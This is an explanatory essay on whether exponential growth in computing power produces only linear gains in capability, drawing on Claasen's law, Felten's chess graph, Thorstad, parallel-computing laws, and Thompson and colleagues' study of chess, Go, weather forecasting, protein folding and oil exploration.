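# Does exponential growth in computing power produce only linear gains in useful capability?

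## The argument and the terms it uses

Computing power, or compute, is the number of operations a computer performs, either per second or in total for a task. It has grown exponentially for more than half a century, doubling at fairly even intervals. This pattern is usually called Moore's law, after Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel, who forecast in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. In 1975 he put the doubling time at two years. His colleague David House put the doubling time for speed at 18 months, because clock speeds were also rising. Clock speeds stopped rising around 2000 because of heat.

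Useful capability is harder to measure than computing power, and much of it seems not to have grown exponentially. The ratings of chess programs, for instance, have risen by roughly the same number of points each year while the speed of the computers running them has multiplied. Some writers conclude that progress in artificial intelligence (AI) will be gradual even if computing power keeps multiplying. Others reply that the gains look linear because of the units people choose to measure capability. The disagreement matters because if every fixed gain in capability requires doubling computing power, then after twenty such gains the next one takes about a million times as much additional computing power as the first did.

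### Usefulness as the logarithm of technology

In an early version of the argument, Theo Claasen, then chief technology officer of Philips Semiconductors, proposed in 1999 that usefulness is the logarithm of technology, meaning things like memory size, processor speed and disk capacity. Chip designers now call this Claasen's law. A logarithm rises by the same amount each time its input doubles, so under the law, going from 128 to 256 megabytes of memory adds as much usefulness as going from 256 to 512, although the second step takes twice as many megabytes. If technology grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, usefulness therefore grows linearly over time.

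In the conference paper *High speed*, Claasen (1999) asked what the average consumer would gain from "endless boosts of computational power and bandwidth". He also asked whether clock speed, the number manufacturers advertised, was a good measure of a chip's computational power.

The same formula appears in Elektor's *How can a society survive twenty-five years of exponential technology growth?*, which tries to explain why nobody seemed overwhelmed by computers. Over 25 years, the main parameters of information technology had typically improved by a factor of between a thousand and a million. Transport took centuries to become a thousand times faster. A horse cart covers thirty kilometres in a day, an early car in an hour, and a supersonic aeroplane in a minute. The article proposes that people coped easily with computers because "perceived progress" is linear. It uses the logarithm to explain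 how progress feels, and does not fit it to measurements of usefulness.

It remains hard to fit a curve relating computing power to usefulness, because usefulness has no agreed unit. A popular illustration of the law holds that a computer with 128 megabytes of memory would need 128 × 128, or 16,384, megabytes to become twice as useful. But squaring the same amount of memory in kilobytes gives almost 17 million megabytes. The answers differ because the law sets the size of a step (each doubling of computing power adds one increment of usefulness) but does not set a zero point. It therefore gives an interval scale, on which equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, as with degrees Celsius. "Twice as useful" needs a ratio scale, which also has a true zero, as length does.

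Engineers have still found the law apt. Groeneveld (2023), in *Astronomical Scaling*, a talk on chip design, compared a fifty-fold growth in Apple's phone chips since 2010 with a 1.2-fold improvement in cars, then used Claasen's law to relate a smartphone's usefulness to its transistor count. Swan (2009), in *Classen's law* (Swan's spelling), had already used it to argue against forecasts of runaway technological change. If usefulness is the logarithm of technology, then for usefulness to go 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, technology has to go 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536. Swan thought such double-exponential growth unlikely, given how hard the industry was already working to keep up ordinary Moore's law.

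How fast usefulness has grown depends on which uses one counts. Defenders of the law often point out that a modern Ford Mondeo is not much better than a Ford Model T at getting its occupants from A to B. A reader commenting on Swan's post fairly objected that how one gets there matters too. Swan agreed, giving his own two cars, motorcycle and scooter as evidence.

### Four kinds of growth

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every period, and exponentially when it gains the same percentage. Exponential growth can be slow. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a savings account that earns 1% a year. Its balance grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double. Under the version of Moore's law in which computing power doubles every 18 months,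 it grows about 60% a year and doubles 33 times in fifty years, roughly a ten-billion-fold increase.

The other two terms describe how an output depends on an input. Returns are logarithmic when multiplying the input by a fixed factor always adds the same amount to the output. Under a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor that depends on the exponent. If the exponent is one, doubling the input doubles the output, but if it is one half, the input has to quadruple for the output to double.

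In the table below, computing power doubles every two years for twenty years, ten doublings in all, and three imaginary outputs respond to it.

| Year | Computing power | Power law, exponent 1/2 | Power law, exponent 1/10 | Logarithmic, 10 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1.15 | 20 |
| 8 | 16 | 4 | 1.32 | 40 |
| 12 | 64 | 8 | 1.52 | 60 |
| 16 | 256 | 16 | 1.74 | 80 |
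| 20 | 1,024 | 32 | 2.00 | 100 |

The logarithmic output grows linearly over time. Both power-law outputs grow exponentially, but more slowly than computing power, with one doubling every four years and the other every twenty. Diminishing returns therefore turn exponential growth into linear growth only if they are logarithmic or very close to it.

Over a short record, a weak power law is hard to distinguish from a logarithm. With an exponent of one tenth, the output gains 0.15 in the first four years and 0.26 in the last four. If those figures were somewhat noisy, few people could tell the curve from a straight line by eye. The difference becomes clear only over many more doublings.

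Writers on this subject use "linear" in two senses, sometimes on the same page. An output that is linear in computing power doubles when computing power doubles, so it grows exponentially over time if computing power does. An output that is linear over time gains the same amount each year. To tell which sense is meant, it helps to check whether the horizontal axis is computing power or time.

### Felten's chess graph

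The best-known graph used to support the argument shows computer chess performance from the 1980s onwards. Felten presented it in January 2018, in a second post for Princeton CITP, using data from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. The horizontal axis shows years and the vertical axis shows Elo rating, a measure of a player's strength. A given difference in rating between two players predicts the same expected score whatever their level. A player rated 100 points higher is expected to score 64% of the available game points, with a draw counting as half a win.

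Felten found the line "remarkably linear over more than 30 years". Computing capacity grew exponentially over the same period, and he estimated that chess algorithms improved at a similar exponential rate. Exponential inputs had therefore produced a linear output in Elo ratings, which he called the natural measure of chess skill. Critics questioned whether Elo is the natural measure, and Felten discussed how to measure skill in his next post.

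The graph has two exponential inputs, hardware and algorithms. Suppose each improved by 60% a year. Together they would improve by 156% a year, doubling about every nine months instead of every 18. A reader who has only Moore's law in mind, and so credits the whole rise in ratings to hardware, would think that doubling the hardware adds twice as many points as it does. The diminishing returns in chess would therefore be steeper than the graph suggests to that reader.

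Felten thought it very plausible that designing new machines is like chess, though he did not claim that every task is. He used this possibility, as Thorstad later did, to cast doubt on the idea that self-improving AI would set off an intelligence explosion.

### Thorstad's transistors

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, wrote in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that on almost any metric, exponential growth in computer capacities "has led at best to linear growth in performance". He based this on a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs.

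Thorstad then added an argument that does not depend on a performance metric. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, an increase by a factor of about 33 million. That is 25 doublings in fifty years, which matches Moore's own two-year figure. Felten's 33 doublings over a similar span come from the 18-month figure for speed and capacity. The two estimates differ by a factor of 256, so it matters which "Moore's law" a writer means. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, Thorstad reasoned, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent since 1972. He expected many readers to find this implausible. He wrote that anyone who asserts it must say what notion of intelligence would make it true and explain why intelligence in that sense would bring the powers that people attribute to very intelligent machines.

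As an argument against proportionality this is persuasive, at least to common sense, which is what Thorstad appeals to here.​​​​​​​

However, disbelief in a 33-million-fold gain does not help to choose among different kinds of sublinear returns, in which output grows less than in proportion to input. Under a power law with an exponent of one half, a 33-million-fold increase in input produces a 5,700-fold gain in output. With an exponent of one tenth, the gain is less than sixfold, which hardly anyone would find absurd. Under logarithmic returns, the gain is 25 equal steps.

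The choice matters because Thorstad goes on to say that if intelligence grows sublinearly in computing capacity, then exponential growth in intelligence would need superexponential growth in capacity. This is true of logarithmic returns, the case Swan had worked with, but not of power laws, where exponential growth in capacity still produces exponential growth in intelligence, at a lower rate. Thorstad mentions in a footnote that research on scaling laws projects a power law between inputs such as training data and a model's test loss, which is its error on data held back from training. He correctly notes that this falls short of proportionality and takes it as support, but a power law is not a logarithm, and a fall in error does not necessarily mean a rise in intelligence.

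Thorstad anticipated the objection that chess ratings and weather forecasts are poor proxies for intelligence. He replied that critics "are welcome to supply alternative metrics which show consistent patterns of exponential increase", and added that nobody had yet supplied a plausible one. He also responded to the suggestion that progress is slow only because successive improvements get harder, saying that this moves the problem elsewhere without solving it.

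The challenge is useful because opponents could meet it. Its weakness is that Thorstad gives no test for whether a metric is a "plausible" measure of intelligence, so the two sides can go on rejecting each other's curves. He also doesn't say why the metrics that produce straight lines count as plausible.

### Returns, time and value

Writers on both sides tend to conflate three claims: that returns to computing power are logarithmic, that capability rises linearly over calendar time, and that the value of capability rises linearly. Each can be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

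A graph of capability against computing power does not show how much of the gain came from the computing power. For example, an imaginary chess program gains 50 Elo points a year for ten years, while the computers that run it double in speed every two years. Over the decade it gains 500 points and the hardware doubles in speed five times, so its rating plotted against the number of doublings is a straight line that rises 100 points per doubling. Logarithmic returns to computing power would produce this line, but so would other causes. If the programmers produced the whole gain by improving how the program searches and judges positions, and the original program plays no better on the new machines than on the old ones, the return to computing power alone is zero. If the programmers contributed half of the gain, the return is 50 points per doubling. The graph is the same in each case, so telling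 them apart requires running the same program on different amounts of computing power.

Besides improving their algorithms, AI developers collect more data and spend more money. They can buy more chips, so the computing power that goes into a task can grow faster than the number of transistors per chip. Capability may therefore not rise in a straight line over time, even if returns are logarithmic. If each doubling of computing power adds ten points to a capability score, a developer whose computing power doubles every two years gains five points a year, and one who spends enough to double it every six months gains twenty. If the doublings keep getting faster, capability curves upwards even though the returns are still logarithmic, and it flattens if the money runs out.

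Felten's graph is direct evidence of how capability changed over time. It bears on returns to computing power only through the combined effect of hardware and algorithms, as Felten acknowledges by listing both. Thorstad draws a conclusion about returns to computing capacity, but he cites a pattern in which performance and computing power both rose over the years while other things also changed.

Claasen's law is about value, which needs a separate argument, and Felten offers one in the post with the chess graph. He writes that a ten-billion-fold improvement in computing has not made people ten billion times happier, because nobody values computing power deeply for its own sake. People have to turn it into something they care about, such as health, by finding drugs or evaluating treatments better, and he thinks the returns to such efforts diminish sharply. He compares the result to a savings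 account earning 1%, which grows slowly but still exponentially.

Value can also rise by more or less than capability does. A hundred-point Elo advantage gives the same expected score anywhere on the scale, but a team that wants its program to beat the world champion will care most about the hundred points that take it past him. If a casual player already loses every game to a phone, another hundred points for the phone's program are worth nothing to that player.

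## Why a hard task can absorb exponential computing power

Returns can diminish at two points between a chip and a useful result. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip may not double its operations per second, and doubling the operations may not make the result twice as good. Formulas describe several of these losses, and some are power laws while others are logarithms.

### From transistors to speed

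A core is the part of a chip that carries out a program's instructions. Under a rule of thumb that chip designers call Pollack's rule, the speed of a single core grows roughly with the square root of the number of transistors in it:

speed ∝ √(number of transistors)

Doubling the transistors makes the core about 41% faster, and a hundred times as many transistors make it ten times as fast.

The rule is named after Fred Pollack, who directed Intel's microprocessor research. His *New Microarchitecture Challenges in the Coming Generations of CMOS Process Technologies* compared new Intel designs with their predecessors in the same manufacturing process. A new design typically took up two to three times the area and ran 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. These speedups are close to the square roots of two and three, which are about 1.4 and 1.7, so the rule fits well, though it rests on a handful of designs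 from one company. It also assumes that nothing outside the core, such as slow memory, limits the program's speed.

While clock speeds were still rising, users hardly noticed this loss. Every two years or so, doubling the number of transistors made the core about 40% faster, and quicker switching added another 40%, so speed nearly doubled. That stopped when clock speeds levelled off. Hill and Marty (2017) estimated in *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* that cores were about 20 times slower than they would have been if their speed had kept doubling every 18 months since 2003.

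In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) looked at standard speed tests, mostly of servers. Performance had improved about a hundredfold since 2000, while doubling every two years would have improved it more than 2,000-fold. The time needed for a single task improved more slowly after about 2005, but the number of tasks a computer could finish in a given time kept growing at its old rate until about 2015 because manufacturers were putting more cores on each chip.

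Pollack's rule is a power law with an exponent of one half, so it slows exponential growth without making it linear. It also matters only if computing power is measured by counting transistors, as Thorstad did, because a count of operations per second already reflects the loss.

### Dividing the work among many cores

Using several cores avoids much of the square-root loss. Suppose a chip has room for 64 small cores. A single large core filling the same space would be eight times as fast as one small core, but the 64 small cores together can do 64 times as much work per second as one, if programmers can divide the work evenly.

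Often they cannot, because some steps need the results of earlier ones. The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that these steps would limit what extra processors could achieve. Suppose a programmer can spread a fraction f of a program's running time over n cores and has to leave the rest on one core. Amdahl's law then gives

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 75% of a program's work can be split among cores, even infinitely many cores make the program only four times as fast, because the remaining quarter takes as long as before. If 99% can be split, 1,024 cores make it 91 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than 100 times as fast.

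Amdahl's law assumes that the task stays the same size. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson objected that people usually give a bigger machine a bigger problem, such as a physical simulation with a finer grid. Steps like loading the program hardly grow with the problem, so their share of the work shrinks. If they take a share s of the running time on a machine with n processors, the speedup is n − (n − 1)s. Gustafson's group at Sandia National Laboratories reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 for three simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors.

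Here are the two formulas side by side, assuming 1% of the running time goes to steps that can't be split between cores. Amdahl measures that 1% when the program runs on a single core, and Gustafson when it runs on the parallel machine.

| Cores | Speedup if the task stays the same (Amdahl) | Speedup if the task grows (Gustafson) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 | 16 |
| 64 | 39 | 63 |
| 256 | 72 | 253 |
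| 1,024 | 91 | 1,014 |

Gustafson's reply explains how to keep a thousand processors busy, but not how useful it is to solve the bigger problem. In a three-dimensional simulation, halving the distance between grid points requires eight times as many points. It usually also requires halving the time step, so the number of operations rises sixteenfold. A machine that does 1,024 times as many operations can therefore make the grid only about 5.7 times finer.

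The speedup also depends on the chip's layout. *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2007) combines Amdahl's law with the assumption that a core's speed grows with the square root of its area. In this model, a chip with room for 1,024 small cores runs a program in which 99% of the work can be done in parallel. Merging some of the small cores into one large core, which handles the steps that have to run in order, raises the best possible speedup from 91 to 531. The large core uses area inefficiently, since tripling its speed takes nine times the area, but the rest of the chip would be idle during those steps anyway. The calculation leaves out memory and assumes that each part of the program is either perfectly divisible or not divisible at all, so 531 is an upper bound.

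Slow memory can limit a program's speed, just as an indivisible step can. According to the magazine Asterisk, operations per second rose 90,000-fold over twenty years, while the rate at which memory delivers data rose only 30-fold. Suppose a program originally spent half its time calculating and half waiting for memory. With both improvements, it would run about 60 times as fast, unless programmers or chip designers found a way to fetch data less often.

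### How AI chips escape part of the loss

Developers train most large AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with thousands of small cores. Training consists mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a GPU can calculate many entries of the result at once, so the divisible fraction f is very high. Developers also tend to follow Gustafson's pattern, using additional chips to train bigger models on more data.

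GPUs have improved much more than the growth in transistors alone would suggest. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a talk by NVIDIA, a leading GPU maker, reports that the speed at which a single chip runs AI models rose about 1,000-fold in ten years. Better manufacturing processes contributed a factor of only 2.5, while shorter number formats contributed about 16 and instructions that each do more work about 12.5. A later version of the slides, on the website of the US National Academies, gives a 5,000-fold increase over twelve years, including a factor of 3 from the manufacturing process and 2 from larger chips.

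These are a manufacturer's figures for peak speed, and part of the increase comes from using less precise numbers. The early chips in the comparison worked with 32-bit numbers and the latest with 4-bit ones, which AI models can often tolerate. Reducing precision does save computation, but engineers can't keep doing it for long because only four bits remain.

Joining many GPUs together wastes some of their computing power, because they have to exchange data. Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on increasing numbers of GPUs. In one experiment they gave each GPU the same amount of work, so the total work grew with the number of GPUs. As that number rose from 128 to 2,048, the text each GPU processed per second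 fell by 37%. Sixteen times as many GPUs therefore processed about ten times as much text per second. Power use per GPU fell by only 6%, so the electricity needed for each word rose.

Another experiment kept the total amount of work per training step fixed, as Amdahl's law assumes. The system achieved 40% of its theoretical maximum speed with 16 GPUs, but less than 15% with 256, so sixteen times as many GPUs increased speed less than sixfold. These figures are for the best way of dividing the work at each number of GPUs. The losses depend on the model and the network connecting the chips, but adding GPUs does not increase usable operations proportionally.

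The loss is still mild compared with logarithmic returns. From 128 to 2,048 GPUs, usable computing power grows roughly as the number of GPUs raised to the power 0.83. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. If a developer's stock of chips grew at that rate purely by adding chips, and the same exponent continued to apply, its usable computing power would still more than double every year. For capability to grow only linearly under those conditions, the diminishing returns would have to come mostly from the task.

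### Search trees

Chess is the simplest example of a task with logarithmic returns. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) explains that a chess program looks ahead to possible positions and evaluates how likely each is to lead to a win. These positions form a tree that branches at every ply, the chess programmers' term for a turn by one player.

If a player has b possible moves at each ply and the program looks d plies ahead, it has to evaluate b × b × b and so on, d times over, or b^d positions. A program that can afford C evaluations therefore reaches a depth of

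d = log(C) / log(b)

With ten possible moves per ply, a program needs 10,000 evaluations to look four plies ahead and 1,000,000 to look six plies ahead. Every tenfold increase in computing power adds one ply. If computing power doubles every two years, the program gains a ply about every six and a half years, so its search depth grows linearly.

The number of possible moves, called the branching factor, determines how much deeper a program can search each time its computing power doubles. In chess, White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies, so there are 400 possible positions after one move each. In Go, there are about 130,000. A million evaluations reach a depth of 4.6 plies (moves by either player) with a branching factor of 20, but only 2.3 plies with a branching factor of 361, the number of points on a Go board. These branching factors apply only to the opening, since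 the number of available moves changes during a game.

The derivation shows that depth is logarithmic in computing power if the program examines every move and evaluating a position always takes the same amount of computation. It doesn't show how much playing strength each additional ply adds. In noughts and crosses, which lasts at most nine plies, a program that searches to the end plays perfectly, so greater depth adds nothing. In a chess position where the only winning line is seven plies long, searching the seventh ply may decide the game even though searching the sixth made no difference. Measuring the average value of a ply requires playing programs against each other at different depths.

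### Chaos and the weather

Weather forecasts get their logarithm from the atmosphere, which is chaotic: small differences in its starting state grow until they change the weather everywhere. Forecasters never know the temperature, pressure and wind at every point, so their calculations start with some error. While that error is small, it grows roughly exponentially. If the initial error is e and it doubles every T days, then after t days it is

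error = e × 2^(t/T)

The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some limit E. Solving for the time gives

useful lead time = T × log₂(E/e)

Suppose a forecast's error doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches a fixed limit, 32 times its initial size. That takes five doublings, so the forecast is useful for ten days. If forecasters halve the initial error, it takes one more doubling to reach the limit, which adds two days. Each further halving adds another two days, so extending the forecast from ten days to twenty requires an initial error 32 times smaller.

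The logarithm relates lead time to accuracy, so relating lead time to computing power also requires knowing how much computing power it takes to halve the initial error. Suppose, for illustration, that halving the grid spacing halves this error and takes sixteen times as many operations. Each sixteenfold increase in computing power then extends the forecast by two days, and going from ten days to twenty takes about a million times as much computing power. This probably overstates the benefit of computing power, since the initial error also depends on measurements from satellites, balloons and ground stations, and a finer grid can't replace missing measurements.

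In this formula, lead time has no upper limit, because every halving of the error adds another two days. Forecasts of the real atmosphere do seem to have a limit, because errors on small scales grow faster than errors on large scales. A mistake about a single thunderstorm can double within hours and then spread to larger weather systems. As forecasters remove the large errors and turn to the small ones, each halving adds less time. If the first halving added two days, the second one day, the third half a day and so on, the total would never exceed four days.

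The meteorologist Edward Lorenz made an argument of this kind in the 1960s. Meteorologists now commonly put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks, though this estimate comes from models and is uncertain. Near such a limit, returns are worse than logarithmic, because each multiplication of computing power by the same factor extends the forecast by less than the one before. The limit applies to the weather on a particular day. Forecasters can still say something about the average over a season, which depends on influences that change more slowly, such as ocean temperatures.

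### What happens when the algorithm changes

These examples have logarithmic returns, but not all hard tasks do. Sampling noise in computer-generated images, for instance, falls as a power law, as does the prediction error of language models. The formulas for speed and search also describe a fixed method run on more hardware, but programmers keep changing their methods.

Chess programs commonly use alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the final choice. If a program has found a safe move and then finds that another loses the queen, it doesn't need to work out how else the second move is bad. In the best case, when the program examines the strongest moves first, pruning reduces the number of evaluations to roughly its square root. With ten moves per ply, a twelve-ply search then takes about two million evaluations instead of a trillion. This effectively lowers the branching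 factor from 10 to about 3.2. Depth still grows logarithmically with computing power, but at best each doubling adds twice as many plies as it would in a full search.

Programmers can also improve the evaluation, so that a program plays well without looking as far ahead. Better evaluation takes more computing per position, and most programs balance it against search depth. AlphaZero, a 2017 program from the AI company DeepMind, relies more on evaluating positions than on searching deeply.

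Such changes can add up to large gains. Thompson and colleagues cite a study that found that a modern chess program running on a 1994 personal computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then world champion. Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat him a few years later, examined 200 million positions per second. The modern program's developers tuned it by running huge numbers of test games on fast computers, so part of what looks like progress in algorithms came from computing power used beforehand.

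Sometimes a better method removes the need for search. In the game of Nim, two players take turns removing counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The tree of possible games grows enormously with the number of counters, but mathematicians have known since 1901 that a short calculation on the sizes of the heaps gives a winning move whenever one exists. The fact that programs searching the tree need exponentially growing computing power therefore doesn't show that Nim itself requires it.

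Not every game has such a shortcut. Mathematicians have proved that, for chess generalised to boards of any size, the time needed to play perfectly must grow exponentially with the size of the board in the worst case. But the proof concerns perfect play on ever larger boards, and a program can beat every human on the ordinary board without playing perfectly. For tasks such as designing a drug or a better computer, nobody has a comparable proof, or even an agreed way to count the branches.

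Better algorithms help less when the system being predicted is chaotic. In weather forecasting, a better algorithm can combine measurements more accurately, which reduces the initial error, or produce the same forecast with fewer operations. It can't change how fast errors grow in the atmosphere, so the two-week limit, if right, applies to every forecasting program.

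## The record in chess, Go, weather, protein folding and oil exploration

Search trees and chaos are reasons to expect logarithmic returns, but only the historical record can show whether real systems have had them. The main evidence comes from a study by Thompson and colleagues, which Thorstad relied on. They collected figures on computing power and performance in five fields and concluded that in all five, computing power had to grow exponentially for performance to grow linearly. MIT News described the study as a working paper, which usually means that it had not yet been peer reviewed.

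### Five straight lines

For each field, Thompson and colleagues fitted an equation of the form

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

Here b is the change in performance that goes with a tenfold increase in computing power. The equation gives a straight line on a graph whose horizontal axis runs 1, 10, 100, 1,000. The table shows estimates of b and the change in performance each implies for a doubling of computing power.

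| Field | Measure of performance | Observations | Change per tenfold increase | Change per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 31 | +242 points | +73 points |
| Go | Elo rating | 104 | +246 points | +74 points |
| Weather | Error of three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | −0.33 °F | −0.10 °F |
| Protein folding | GDT_TS score (0 to 100) | 5 | +6.7 points | +2.0 points |
| Oil exploration | BP's drilling success rate | 33 | +43 percentage points | +13 percentage points |

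A chess program with a 242-point advantage should score about 80% against its opponent. The slope for Go is almost the same. This is surprising because a Go program has many more moves to consider at each ply, so a tenfold increase in computing power adds less depth to its search. Either an extra ply is worth more in Go than in chess, or the slopes reflect something besides deeper search.

Protein folding is the problem of working out the three-dimensional shape that a protein's chain of amino acids takes up, which helps in designing drugs. Assessors score a prediction by laying it over the real shape and finding what percentage of the amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score, called GDT_TS, is the average of the four percentages. A prediction with 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its amino acids within those distances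 scores 70.

R² measures how closely the observations follow a line. It is the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for, and it equals 1 if every observation lies exactly on the line. In these five fields, R² ranges from 0.49 for Go to 0.94. Go's value may be the lowest because Go programmers changed their methods so thoroughly, turning to random sampling of games around 2006 and to neural networks about a decade later.

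### A logarithm or a weak power law

Thompson and colleagues fitted both logarithms and power laws to the same data, and the two fit about equally well. The logarithm has the higher R² in chess (0.88 against 0.80), and the power law has the higher R² in Go (0.63 against 0.49). They nonetheless present their logarithms as a departure from the power law that economists usually assume between inputs and outputs. The exponents of the fitted power laws lie between 0.02 and 0.11, so a tenfold increase in computing power changes the outcome by a factor of between 1.05 and 1.29.

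Those R² values are not strictly comparable. Fitting a power law involves taking the logarithm of performance as well as of computing power, so its R² describes variation in the logarithm of the rating instead of in the rating itself. This gives more weight to errors at low ratings. Suppose one program has a rating of 1,100 where the curve gives 1,000, and another has 3,000 where the curve gives 2,900. Both errors are 100 points, but on the logarithmic scale the weaker program's error is almost three times as large, and because the fit squares errors, it counts about eight times as much. A fairer test would convert the power law's results back into Elo points and then compare the two curves' errors.

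A more basic problem for the two games is that the logarithm of an Elo rating has no clear meaning, because Elo is an interval scale with an arbitrary zero. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change the power law without changing any prediction about a game. A program that rises from 1,000 to 2,000 while its computing power grows ten-thousandfold has an exponent of 0.075, but after the adjustment it rises from 2,000 to 3,000 and the exponent is 0.044. We can therefore learn little about chess from the poorer fit of a power law to its ratings. A power law does make sense for winning odds, which are the exponentiated form of Elo, and a straight line in Elo against the logarithm of computing power is a power law in those odds.

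The comparison makes more sense in the other three fields, where zero has a clear meaning. A forecast error of zero is a perfect forecast, a GDT_TS of zero means that no amino acid is close to its correct position, and a success rate of zero means that every well failed. The larger the exponent, the easier it is to distinguish a power law from a logarithm. If the two curves agree at the start and again after a millionfold increase in computing power, then after a thousandfold increase they differ by only 1% with an exponent of 0.02, but by 30% with an exponent of 0.11. A long record with little noise should reveal a 30% difference, but the protein folding record has only five observations.

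The data therefore support steeply diminishing returns more strongly than logarithmic returns in particular. The distinction hardly matters for planning next year's computer purchases, but the long-run argument holds only if returns are logarithmic.

### Where the lines have to end

Three of the five lines cannot continue indefinitely, because their measures have limits. If a three-day forecast has a hypothetical average error of 3 °F and each tenfold increase in computing power removes a third of a degree, the error reaches zero after nine increases and would be negative after a tenth. Under a power law, the error never reaches zero. If the first tenfold increase removes a third of a degree and each later one reduces the error by the same percentage as the first, the error is still about 1 °F after nine increases. Even that is probably too optimistic, because chaos limits how accurate forecasts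 can be.

A protein score of 60 would reach the maximum of 100 after six tenfold increases. Scores with a ceiling often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as they approach the top. The middle of such a curve is nearly straight, so a straight line will fit data from the middle well but reveal little about either end.

In oil exploration, the estimated gain is 43 percentage points in drilling success rate for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, the growth in BP's computing power over the period studied would have raised its success rate by more than 200 points, but a success rate can rise by at most 100. Thompson and colleagues reconcile the estimate with the actual success rates by assuming that drilling would otherwise have become less successful every year. Some decline is plausible, since oil companies tend to drill the most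 promising sites first.

But the estimated benefit of computing power then depends heavily on the size of that decline. For example, a company's success rate might rise by one percentage point a year while its computing power grows tenfold every six years. If nothing else changed, computing power added 6 points per tenfold increase. If drilling was also getting harder, by enough to lower the success rate by one point a year, computing power added 12. For the estimate to reach 43 points, that decline must have been more than six points a year. Thompson and colleagues attach their own caveats to the BP result. It deserves the least weight of the five because it comes from a single company, whose success rate also depends on where it chose to drill.

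### How much of the slope is due to computing power

Thompson and colleagues say that computing power explains 49% to 94% of the performance improvements in these fields. R² can't establish a claim that strong, because it measures how closely two things move together, and any two things that rise steadily over the years will do that. When computing power grows exponentially, its logarithm rises in a nearly straight line over time, so the calendar year would predict chess ratings almost as well.

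As in Felten's chess graph, methods improved as machines got bigger, so the slope b combines the effects of both. Weather services, for example, improved their equations and their use of satellite data while installing new supercomputers.

Comparing changes instead of levels reduces this problem. If computing power drives performance, performance should rise more between two observations when computing power rises more. A shared upward trend alone can't produce this pattern. Thompson and colleagues ran this test too, and found only a weak relationship in chess. For weather forecasts four to seven days ahead, the relationship was not statistically significant, meaning chance could easily account for it.

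This weakens the causal claim but does not refute it. A weather service may take years to make full use of a new supercomputer, so the benefit may not appear in the same interval as the purchase. Taking differences also removes the long-run trend, which contains most of the information, and leaves the year-to-year noise. With 22 observations, even a real effect could be hard to detect.

Thompson and colleagues also looked at a case in which the method stayed the same: Rosetta@home, which runs the protein-folding program Rosetta on volunteers' computers. The size of the gain they found depends on the units of their score. If the score runs from 0 to 1, a tenfold increase in computing power added only 0.3 to 0.8 points on the usual 100-point scale, but their text describes the gain as 3–8%. The larger figures would be close to the historical slope of 6.7 points. The smaller ones would mean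 that computing power alone accounted for at most about an eighth of that slope, and better methods for most of the rest.

They defend the causal reading with two kinds of evidence. First, practitioners run operational tests of how additional computing power affects their own results. Second, organisations keep paying for bigger machines, which suggests they think the machines are worth the money. Economists call this kind of evidence revealed preference. BP and the weather services have experts who know their systems well, and they would be unlikely to keep buying supercomputers for decades if the machines didn't help.

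The operational tests are better evidence than purchasing decisions because they can hold the method fixed. Purchases show that buyers expected a worthwhile benefit, but not how large the benefit was or whether it grew logarithmically with computing power. An oil company that loses tens of millions of dollars on each dry well might sensibly buy a supercomputer even if a tenfold increase in computing power raised its success rate by two percentage points instead of 43.

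Some gains can't be divided into a share from computing power and a share from better methods. Suppose a new forecasting method is too slow for the old computer, and the old method does no better on the new computer, but the new method on the new computer cuts the error by one degree. Neither would have reduced the error alone, so it makes no sense to credit one of them with 70% of the gain. Much of the progress in these fields probably happened this way. If so, Thompson and colleagues are right that progress needed computing power, but someone who bought only the hardware would have gained much less than the slope suggests.

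### AlphaFold

In protein folding, a change of method soon produced gains far larger than the slope implied. Every two years, research groups in the CASP contest predict the shapes of proteins that experimenters have worked out but not yet published. On the hardest proteins, the best group's median GDT_TS, an accuracy score out of 100, was about 40 in 2016. DeepMind entered AlphaFold, a program built on neural networks, in 2018 and reached nearly 60. A redesigned version reached 87 in 2020, with a median of 92.4 over all the proteins in the contest.

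At 6.7 points per tenfold increase, a rise of 47 points in four years would have taken about ten million times as much computing power. The comparison is rough, because the gain per tenfold increase may be different for the hardest proteins. But no research group's computing power grew nearly that much between 2016 and 2020. DeepMind said training the 2020 version took a few weeks on hardware equivalent to 100 to 200 GPUs, which was modest by the standards of large AI models at the time.

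AlphaFold also needed data from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over half a century and put in a public archive, and it needed modern chips. Judging by peak speeds, the fastest supercomputer of 2000 would have taken decades to do the same training. Computing power therefore made AlphaFold possible, but the amount of computing power does not account for the size of the gain.

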